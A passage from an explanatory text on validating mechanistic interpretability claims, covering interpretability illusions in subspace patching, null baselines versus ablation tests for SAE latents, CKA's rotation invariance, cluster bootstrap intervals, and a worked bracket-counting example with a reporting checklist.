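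Suppose the activation along the verb direction is −0.8 for any singular subject. The activations for "the man" are then (−1, −0.8), and those for "the woman" are (1, −0.8). DAS could choose the direction halfway between the two axes. Replacing the component of "the man" along this direction with that of "the woman" adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 0.2), so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

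A rotation can carry over at most half of the difference in gender to the verb direction, so the trick works only if the genders are far enough apart. A general linear map doesn't have this limit, because it can read from one direction and write to another with any strength.

This extends a dispute about subspace patching, another name for swaps like those in DAS. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which a swap combines two directions. One distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while the other could affect the output but normally stays constant. The swap activates the second direction and changes the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. The swap may also produce activations unlike those of any real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this wider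 problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a swap can involve a direction with no effect on the output and still be faithful. For example, a model might store a variable in two coordinates, but the next layer might read only one of them. The best direction for a swap would then include the unread coordinate, but the model would still be using the variable.

The original warning about successful swaps still applies, although the reply is right that an inactive component does not prove an illusion. Swapping only the part that later layers read can help distinguish an illusion from real use of the variable. If the model uses the variable, this part differs between the two inputs, and the swap still works. In the gender example, the verb direction is at −0.8 for both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing. This check is easy when the next step is a single linear layer, but much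 harder when many non-linear layers follow.

Sutter and colleagues also found misleading matches in real models. Their map rotated the activations and then applied a general linear map to two of the coordinates, making it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

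The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it stores a variable for carrying the one. If it does, swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map produced the predicted change with high accuracy.

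To test whether the model used this variable, the team moved prompts to points across the two-dimensional plane the map had found. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed only along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts were already in the regions that produced the matching verbs. The team could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which suggests that the map connected two unrelated directions.

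Ablating the plane lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating ten random planes gave an average of 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The plane may matter slightly more than a random one, but nearly half of all two-digit sums involve a carry, so removing a necessary carry variable should lower accuracy far more. Other components might have compensated for the loss, and Llama may still store a carry variable in a non-linear form.

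## What beating a null does not show

Suppose the token "Monday" comes next 100 times as often when a certain SAE latent is active as it does on average. A random direction would almost never show this pattern, so the latent easily beats a random baseline. That is good evidence that the latent is associated with "Monday", but the network may not use it to predict "Monday", because later layers could ignore it. A null baseline helps reject candidates that show no more than a chance association, but interpreting the ones that pass takes other evidence.

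### Three rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures this gap with two kinds of test. A descriptive test checks the property that made a candidate interesting, such as its association with a token. A consequence test checks something else that should be true if the interpretation is right, such as worse predictions of that token after ablation. The paper defines three rates:

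- The null acceptance rate (NAR) is the share of deliberately empty candidates that pass the descriptive test.
- The positive acceptance rate (PAR) is the share of known genuine candidates that pass the descriptive test.
- The consequence agreement rate (CAR) is the share of accepted candidates, not counting nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

A good descriptive test has an NAR near 0 and a PAR near 1. Researchers need both figures, because a test that rejects everything also has an NAR of 0. A low CAR is harder to interpret, because the interpretations may be wrong or the consequence test may miss real effects.

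The paper's simplest case of a high NAR comes from physics. Physicists often replace the many variables of a system with a few, and then check whether the current values of those few predict their later values. If the replacement maps every state to zero, the prediction is always zero, which is always correct. This empty model passed the check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and failed on the other five only because of numerical errors. A second test, which measured how well the reduced variables preserved measurable quantities of the original system, rejected it every time.

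### Enriched latents and what ablation found

The paper's SAE experiment shows the opposite pattern, because no nulls were accepted but many of the accepted latents were unsupported. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They split 1,200 sequences of Wikipedia text by article, using 60% to train the SAEs, 20% to label the latents and 20% to test the labels by ablation.

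A latent's label was the next token with the highest enrichment:

enrichment = P(token comes next | latent is active) / P(token comes next)

A latent passed the descriptive test if this enrichment ratio was above 4. The test included only tokens that occurred at least 60 times, because the ratio is misleading for rare ones. If a latent is active at 100 of 100,000 positions, including every occurrence of a token, the ratio is 1,000 even if the token occurred only three times.

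The four nulls for each SAE were a random direction, a latent's direction with its coordinates shuffled, a latent's direction with added noise, and a latent that was almost never active. All 16 nulls failed, with enrichments of at most 1.2. These nulls were easy to beat. The original latents had enrichments of 137 to 187, and the noisy copies lost almost all of that. Latents from a network with random weights would be much harder to beat, because many of them respond to a single word. A latent active on "San", for example, would be highly enriched for "Francisco".

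The researchers then took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE and subtracted each latent's contribution from the residual stream. They measured the rise in the model's loss, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the correct next token, and computed

S = (rise where the label comes next − rise elsewhere) / standard error

The ablation supported a label if S was above 1.96 and the loss rose where the label came next.

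Ablating any active latent can disturb predictions, so the researchers matched each latent with three control latents from the same SAE that had similar firing rates and activation sizes but different labels. They ablated the controls and measured the effect on the original latent's label.

| Model and layer | Latents | Labels supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
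| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | |

The table covers 405 of the 600 latents. Another 191 had labels that were too rare in the last part of the text, and four had no suitable control. Among those 191 latents, 118 had the same label, the "send" of "Townsend", which came up 140 times in one article and never in the test text. The 600 latents therefore represent far fewer than 600 separate findings. The confidence interval for the difference between latents and controls, 29 to 58 percentage points, is wide because it allows for latents that share a label.

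The 0.5% rate for controls is slightly too low, because a latent's controls counted as supported only if at least two of the three passed. With one control per latent, the rate was 2%, about what chance alone would produce at this threshold, and the gap was almost the same.

The researchers chose their main measure before the first run with matched controls. That run gave 46% against 7%. They then changed several parts of the analysis, including the definition of a label and the form of ablation. The results before and after these changes are similar, so the changes did not create the effect.

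### How sensitive was the ablation test?

A positive control is a case where the claimed relation is known to hold. Here the control was the gradient of the label's logit, the direction in which a small push raises that logit most. Ablating this direction should damage predictions of the label more than other predictions.

In Pythia-160M, ablating these directions usually had the expected relative effect, and the test detected 90% of them. In layer 8 of Pythia-410M, ablation had the wrong relative effect for 93% of them. The test still supported 42% of the real latents there, so the problem is probably with the positive control. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to the activation, whereas ablation removes the activation's existing component in that direction, and that component may have been lowering the logit.

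The Pythia-160M results are therefore the easiest to interpret. The test supported 40% of the latents' labels and none of the controls. If the test detected 90% of real effects, about 44% of the latents would have a real effect. The true share is probably higher, because the gradient directions were chosen for their strong effects and the test is more likely to miss weaker ones.

The results also depended on the type of intervention. Activating latents at positions where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the 405 labels, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. Neither intervention supported 30% of the labels. Activating a latent shows that it can promote a token, while ablating it shows that the model was relying on it. The activation test had no matched controls, so its 65% figure is less reliable.

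Enrichment is informative, since the labels did far better than the controls. But if a researcher wrote "this latent helps the model predict X" for all 405 latents, ablation would support fewer than half of those claims. Stricter selection would not solve the problem, because ablation supported only 55% of the claims even for the ten most enriched latents in each SAE.

### Choosing matched controls

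A matched control should differ from the candidate only in the property the claim is about. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each latent that responds to a single token with five random latents of similar activation size at the same positions. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the single-token latents did more damage to the token's logit than ablating the controls, with p < 10⁻⁹⁴. The p-value is so small largely because there were thousands of pairs, so the effect size is more informative. It was 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the single-token latent did more damage in every pair. Among the quarter of pairs with the weakest activations, it was still 0.27 to 0.43, so strong activation alone does not explain the result.

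The controls in both studies are easier to beat because they have no particular connection to the token being measured. Beating them rules out the explanation that ablating any equally active latent would do the same damage. To show that a latent is special among those associated with the token, a researcher would need controls with a weaker association to that token.

### A rotated map between two networks

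Similarity scores can also fail in a simpler way, by not depending on the claim being tested. Two networks usually represent the same information in different directions, so researchers may fit a linear map that predicts one network's activations from the other's. The map represents the claim that certain directions in the two networks correspond.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced CKA, the global similarity score used in the earlier comparison of vision and language models. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either network's activations doesn't change it, because rotation preserves the lengths and angles it depends on. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives this invariance as a reason for CKA's popularity in comparing networks with different starting weights or architectures. The invariance helps when comparing the overall shape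 of two sets of activations, but it also means CKA can't check whether a map between them matches the right directions. A rotated map could send one network's "plural" direction to the other's "past tense" direction without changing the score.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows this on four pairs of Pythia models. The researchers fitted each map on half of the text and tested it on the other half. They also tested the map's effect on the models' behaviour by changing the first model's activation at one position, using the map to apply the same change to the second model, and correlating the resulting shifts in the two models' predictions. The table gives medians over the four pairs.

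| Map | R² on held-out text | CKA | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted normally | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Fitted normally, then rotated at random | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Fitted to a network with random weights | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The rotated map has a negative R² because its predictions are as large as before but point in unrelated directions, so they do worse than always predicting the mean. The map fitted on disjoint text is more troubling because it predicted activations fairly well but did not transfer effects.

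The descriptive test accepted a map if either R² or CKA was above 0.5, and it accepted 12 of 20 nulls. CKA alone would also have accepted 12, and R² alone would have accepted two. In a repeat with ESM-2, a family of protein models, CKA accepted 12 of 15 nulls and R² accepted none, but R² would also have rejected at least two of the three real maps. The intervention test accepted every real map and rejected every null in both experiments. Its main limitation is that the two models must have the same set of possible outputs for their predictions to be comparable.

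CKA can also be low when two networks work well together. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that maps that preserved a network's performance could still lower CKA considerably, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work that set CKA to chosen values while hardly changing what the models did. Comparing CKA with its value on shuffled pairs corrects for the similarity expected by chance, but CKA still doesn't measure whether a map between the networks preserves performance.

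### Why observation is not enough

Guo and colleagues prove that scores computed from a network's activations and outputs on natural prompts do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do, so an association on those prompts does not establish a causal effect.

A small example illustrates the proof. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and two prompts produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the outputs 0 and 1. The rest of the network might compute x₁, x₁ + 5x₂ or x₁ − 5x₂. All three functions give the right outputs for both prompts, so every correlation, probe and significance test would be identical. But raising x₂ by 1 changes the output by 0, 5 or −5, depending on which function the network computes. The general proof uses many coordinates and adds a slope in a direction along which the observed activations never vary. This leaves the observations unchanged but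 lets the intervention have an effect of any size and either sign.

The result applies whenever the average change an intervention makes to activations is not a combination of differences between observed activations. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups that had the same task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the differences covered at most ten dimensions out of thousands, and over 99.9% of a typical steering change lay outside them. Larger groups would cover more dimensions. The theorem shows that observation can't guarantee a correct answer, but it doesn't show that answers based on observation are usually wrong.

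Researchers with access to the weights can predict an ablation's effect by multiplying the gradient of the output by the planned change in activation. When an ablation had any effect, these predictions had the right sign over 90% of the time, far more often than a linear probe's.

That comparison disadvantages the probe because it counts every prediction of no change as wrong. Guo and colleagues also compared the probe with the gradient on 756 latent-task pairs. Both methods predicted a non-negligible effect in 331 of them, and they agreed on its sign in 217 of those, or 66%. The probe therefore does better than a coin toss when it predicts an effect. But even when the signs agreed, it overstated the effect by a median factor of 7.5 to 11, depending on the model.

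Gradient estimates also have limits, because they are accurate only when the output changes roughly linearly with steering strength. When the team steered by five times a latent's maximum activation, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for most of the latents in their main comparison. The estimates were much more reliable at one times the maximum. Sets of latents selected by gradient had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets selected by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. A large effect is not always the desired one, so researchers still have to check what the intervention does to the output.

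### Removing one direction and refitting the probe

Even an intervention can fail to test whether a network uses a variable, because it may not remove the variable. A common test is to train a probe, ablate the probe's direction and see whether performance falls. Jiang trained a new probe after the ablation and found that the variable was still there. In a small transformer that tracked bracket depth, both probes were 100% accurate. In a Mamba network (an architecture that updates an internal state as it reads) trained on the odd-or-even task, accuracy was 98.7% before the ablation and 98.8% after it. Removing every direction the probe used, instead of just one, gave the same result.

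Suppose a network stores a value y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If later layers read the second coordinate, performance will not change, even though the network depends on y. If they read the first, performance will collapse, even though y is still available. Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the network needs the variable. This objection applies most strongly to small drops, because a large drop that random directions don't cause is still evidence that the network uses the ablated direction.

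Jiang instead removes a direction, trains a new probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the procedure reaches a limit. Deleting all these directions from the running network is a much stronger test. For the odd-or-even and rearrangement tasks, ablating one direction had reduced the network's accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, which made the representations look unused. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

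The random control is essential because these sets can be very large. For bracket depth, the procedure removed 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions. Removing 100 random dimensions from the transformer reduced its accuracy above chance by 59%, so the comparison is clearer at 32 dimensions, where the procedure's set reduced it by 83% and a random set by 4%. The random sets matched the procedure's sets in number of dimensions, but not necessarily in the amount of variance removed. Matching both, as Jiang did for single directions, would make the test stricter.

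The procedure also removes only information that linear probes can detect. In one run on the odd-or-even task, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to chance, but the network lost no accuracy. The network may have used a non-linear copy of the variable.

### Which check each claim needs

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) has useful terms for distinguishing these claims. It calls a latent a candidate when it is associated with a concept, validated when it also passes tests against matched controls, and causal for a particular output only when an intervention has a large, specific effect that exceeds the effects of matched controls.

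| Claim | Check to add after the null baseline |
|---|---|
| A latent is associated with a concept | New text from different sources, and a known detector of the concept as a positive control |
| A latent contributes to predictions of a concept | Ablation on held-out text, equally active latents as matched controls, and a direction known to affect the concept |
| Steering a latent will have a certain effect | Steering on new prompts at the intended strength |
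| A network needs a variable | Removal until a new probe fails, with random subspaces of the same size and variance as controls |
| A map matches directions in two networks | Transfer of effects through the map on held-out text, with neighbouring layers of one network as a positive control |

These checks can contain mistakes, and toy networks with known features are a good place to find them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) ablates latents in such a network and divides the drop in the matching feature by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation affected the matching feature about as much as the others, however well the latent's direction matches the feature. The study's first steering code also contained an error that a correlation could not reveal. It matched latents to features by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which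 treats opposite directions as equally good matches, and then always pushed in the positive direction. If a latent pointed opposite to its feature, steering would have suppressed the feature instead of increasing it.

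## A complete analysis, from the claim to the report

Besides a null baseline, researchers need to know how much their score would vary with different data, which they can express as a confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

### How many items a correlation needs

For a correlation r between n independent items, the usual calculation starts by transforming r:

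z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), so the interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), converted back to the scale of r. With 20 items and a correlation near zero, the interval is −0.44 to 0.44, the range that applied to the samples of 20 latents in Xie and Al-Moubayed's SHAP study. Their first random sample had a correlation of −0.08 and an interval of −0.51 to 0.37, which includes the 0.24 they found with all 116 latents.

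Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a relation of a given size. To detect a true correlation ρ with 80% power at the 5% level, a study needs about

n = (2.8/z_ρ)² + 3

items, where z_ρ is the transformed value of ρ. For ρ = 0.3 this is about 85 independent items, or a few more with Spearman's rho. For ρ = 0.1 it is about 780. With only 20 items, the power to detect a correlation of 0.3 is about 25%. Even a successful study of that size would be misleading, because only correlations beyond 0.44 count as significant, so it would overstate a true value of 0.3 by almost half or more.

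*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that includes power calculations. The paper cites an earlier finding that standard test sets in language processing are too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report as significant.

### Resampling texts instead of tokens

These formulas assume independent items, and tokens from the same text are not independent. Suppose a study averages a score, such as a probe's accuracy, over k texts of B tokens each. Let c be the intra-class correlation, the share of the score's variance that lies between texts. The effective sample size is then

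n_eff = kB / (1 + c(B − 1))

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of prompts that come in families of 25. With c = 0.1, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one. With the same c, 100 texts of 256 tokens contain 25,600 tokens, which are equivalent to about 970 independent ones. Adding more texts would increase n_eff, but using longer texts would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed k/c, which is 1,000 for k = 100 texts.

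The evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026) is an extreme case, with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Resampling the rows would estimate how the score might change with more variations on the same nine sentences, which is not useful, so the paper resamples sentences instead.

The same method works for texts and is called a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 texts at random from the 100 in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
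2. Keep every token of each drawn text and recompute the score.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Méloux and colleagues point out that a bootstrap can reuse stored activations, so it adds little computation even for a large model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions made standard errors up to three times as large in one set of real language-model evaluations.

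A cluster bootstrap is less reliable with few clusters. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier with about 90% accuracy on texts by different people. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained the true value 91.7% of the time, even with an adjustment for small samples. Also resampling each person's texts raised this to 94.7%. With fewer than 20 people, intervals from the unadjusted cluster bootstrap contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Researchers with only ten long documents should therefore treat their interval as too narrow.

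### Variation between seeds

Resampling the test texts leaves the network and the fitted probe or SAE unchanged, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. An SAE trained from different random starting values may have different latents, so researchers should train it with several seeds and report the spread. Retraining the SAE is enough for a claim about one released model, but a claim about how networks of a certain type learn needs several networks, each trained from its own starting weights.

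Repeating a measurement shows only the variation caused by what changes between repeats. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's ten random samples of 20 latents, rho had a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.18, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.38 for the mean. All ten samples came from the same 116 latents, so more samples would narrow the interval around the value for those latents but add no information about other latents or models.

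### When a score doesn't beat its baseline

A score may fail to beat a null baseline because the study was too small to detect a real relation. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran 150 tests on their samples of 20 latents, and none remained significant after correction. Some of the same relations were significant when they used all 116 latents.

To argue that a relation is absent or negligible, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a relation would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that size. If correlations under 0.1 are negligible, the test requires about 385 independent items, even when the observed correlation is zero.

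A positive control also matters, because more data won't help if the test is insensitive. When Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases, but SHAP's AUC for identifying the latents whose activations had changed was only 0.52, barely better than guessing. They suggest that the deletion changed many latents slightly and warn against treating a failed ablation as evidence that no latent carries the effect.

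### Guarantees for neuron explanations

Confidence intervals are harder to calculate when a method picks the best label for a neuron from a long list. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng bound the error of every candidate's score at once. For accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's measured score differs from its true score by more than

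r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts and n is the number of independent inputs. Dividing δ by |C| is a Bonferroni correction for the search. It follows that the selected concept's true score is within 2r of the best candidate's.

The bound depends on the metric. For IoU, n becomes the number of inputs on which the neuron fires or the concept is present. For AUC, r is divided by √(f(1 − f)), where f is the concept's frequency. Suppose there are 10,000 images and 1,198 candidates, the neuron fires on 5% of images, and the concept appears in 0.1%. With δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.02 for accuracy, about 0.10 for IoU and 0.73 for AUC. The AUC bound is practically useless. Accuracy has the tightest bound but is a poor score for rare concepts, so IoU is the best choice of the three.

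Yan and colleagues also measured stability by resampling the images 100 times and choosing a label each time. They tested two labelling methods on image classifiers. Network Dissection compares a neuron's activations with image regions that people have labelled, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text.

| Network | Runs with the most common label: Network Dissection | Runs with the most common label: CLIP-Dissect |
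|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

Neither method is consistently more stable. On ConvNeXt, an average of seven labels were needed to cover 90% of Network Dissection's runs, so reporting only one would hide a lot of uncertainty. The 100 repeats added only about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time on that network, because the activations had to be computed only once.

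Yan and colleagues also give a minimum probability that a set of frequently chosen labels contains the right one. This guarantee is less secure because it assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all resample one dataset. If that dataset contains no pictures of the right concept, all 100 runs will miss it.

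These methods address estimation error but don't replace a null baseline, because a neuron in a random network also has a best label, and that label may be stable.

### A constructed example: counting open brackets

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher claims that a direction in a language model's residual stream tracks how many brackets are open at each token of code. In "f(a, g(b))", the count is 1 at "a", 2 at "b" and 0 after the last bracket. The code determines the count, so the researcher knows the correct value at every token.

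The researcher collects 200 code files from unrelated projects and cuts each to 256 tokens. On the first 100 texts, they train a linear probe at every layer and choose the best layer by cross-validation, keeping each text in a single fold. To score the chosen direction on the other 100 texts, they calculate Spearman's rho between the bracket count and the activation along the direction in each text, then average over texts. Rho is undefined for texts in which the count never changes, so the researcher needs to set a rule for excluding them before seeing any results.

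The mean rho is 0.62. The researcher compares it with three baselines:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Comparison with 0.62 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole label sequences swapped between texts, 999 times | 95th percentile 0.05 | p = 0.001 | The direction is related to the brackets in each particular text |
| 99 networks with trained embeddings and random blocks | Mean 0.48, standard deviation 0.03, none reaching 0.62 | p = 0.01 | Training the blocks raised the score |
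| Classifier given only position and recent bracket counts | 0.55 | Gain of 0.07 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.11) | The direction contains information that this shortcut misses |

**Swapped labels.** Because the texts are cut to the same length, the researcher can pair the activations from one text with the bracket counts from any other. Each count keeps its position, as in Jiang's experiments. The swapped pairs hardly correlate, so a trend shared by all the texts can't explain the 0.62. The researcher doesn't have to retrain the probe after each swap, because the direction and the layer came from other texts.

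The p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 swaps, is strong evidence against chance, but it doesn't show what produces the relation.

**Random blocks.** The researcher repeats the layer choice and the probe training for each random network. A mean score of 0.48 may seem high for networks whose blocks learned nothing, but there is a simple explanation. With small random weights, attention spreads fairly evenly over the tokens so far, so it passes on roughly their average embedding. A probe that gives opening brackets a weight of +1 and closing brackets a weight of −1 then reads

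(brackets opened − brackets closed)/t

where t is the token's position. This is the number of open brackets divided by t, and it can correlate well with the count itself.

The trained network leads by 0.14, almost five standard deviations. This supports the claim that training the blocks contributed, but the blocks may have learned something simpler than counting, such as whether a bracket appeared recently.

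**Position and recent brackets.** The last baseline tests that explanation with a classifier that predicts the count from the token's position and the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the last few tokens. It also learns from the first 100 texts, and it scores 0.55, which makes it the strongest baseline.

The input-only baseline has to be restricted in this way because a program that reads the whole text can count the brackets perfectly and would score 1, which no probe could beat. The comparison therefore rules out only one shortcut, and a better shortcut might match the probe's score.

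The researcher gets the interval for the gain by resampling the texts and calculating both scores on each sample. The interval excludes zero but is wide relative to the gain. With 25 test texts instead of 100, it would be about twice as wide and would include zero. The interval also leaves out variation from training the probe and the classifier, so the researcher should retrain both on other sets of texts to see how much the gain varies.

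If the paper reported only "rho = 0.62, p = 0.001", readers would probably conclude that the model keeps a fairly good count of open brackets. But a direction that detected only position and recent brackets could score 0.55 with the same p-value, so only the gain of 0.07 over that score is evidence that the direction detects anything more.

A more informative test would use tokens on which the shortcut fails, such as those in a long list whose opening bracket was 40 tokens earlier. The classifier has no recent brackets in its input there, although at least one is still open. If the direction tracks the count, its lead over the classifier should be much larger on these tokens.

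### Testing whether the model uses the direction

An interchange intervention would test whether the model uses the direction, which none of these comparisons shows. Suppose one prompt ends with two brackets open, as in "print(max(a, b", and another ends with one, as in "print(a, b". At the last token of the first prompt, the researcher replaces the activation along the direction with its value from the last token of the second. If the model uses this direction to decide how many brackets to close, it should now close one instead of two.

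The researcher should compare the result with swaps along random directions that have the same variance, and along a direction fitted to recent bracket counts. Swaps between prompts with the same number of open brackets should change nothing. As a positive control, the researcher should replace the whole activation at the last token. If that also has no effect, the model may be reading the brackets again from earlier tokens, and the failure of the smaller swap would be uninformative.

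A successful swap would show that the direction can steer the output. To claim that the model needs the direction, the researcher would also have to ablate it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* treats ablation as a separate test.

The result also depends on which swaps the researcher chooses. Asiaee tested whether a compressed version of a digit classifier responded to swaps the same way as the original. The two agreed in 98.4% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee therefore recommends stating the distribution of inputs and interventions with every score, and trying both mild and severe interventions. For brackets, this means reporting how far apart the counts were in the swapped prompts. An interval around the success rate would apply only to swaps of that kind, and Asiaee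 notes that such an interval can't show whether the metric captures the mechanism of interest.

### A reporting checklist

Méloux and colleagues want every paper that tests an interpretability claim to state its null baselines, its uncertainty and the scope of the claim. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. They also ask researchers who considered only certain kinds of explanation, such as linear directions, to report that restriction as an assumption and not a finding.

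| What to report | In the bracket example |
|---|---|
| Claim | One direction contains information about the number of open brackets, beyond position and recent brackets |
| Score | Mean Spearman's rho per text, on 100 texts of 256 tokens |
| Search | Linear directions at every layer, chosen on 100 other texts |
| Each null and its question | Swapped label sequences: is the agreement above chance? Random blocks: did training the blocks contribute? Position and recent brackets: can a simple shortcut explain the score? |
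| Effect size with interval | 0.07 above the strongest baseline, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.11, from resampling texts |
| Number of draws | 999 swaps and 99 random networks |
| What remains unresolved | Whether the model uses the direction, whether a better shortcut would close the gap, and whether the result holds for longer texts |
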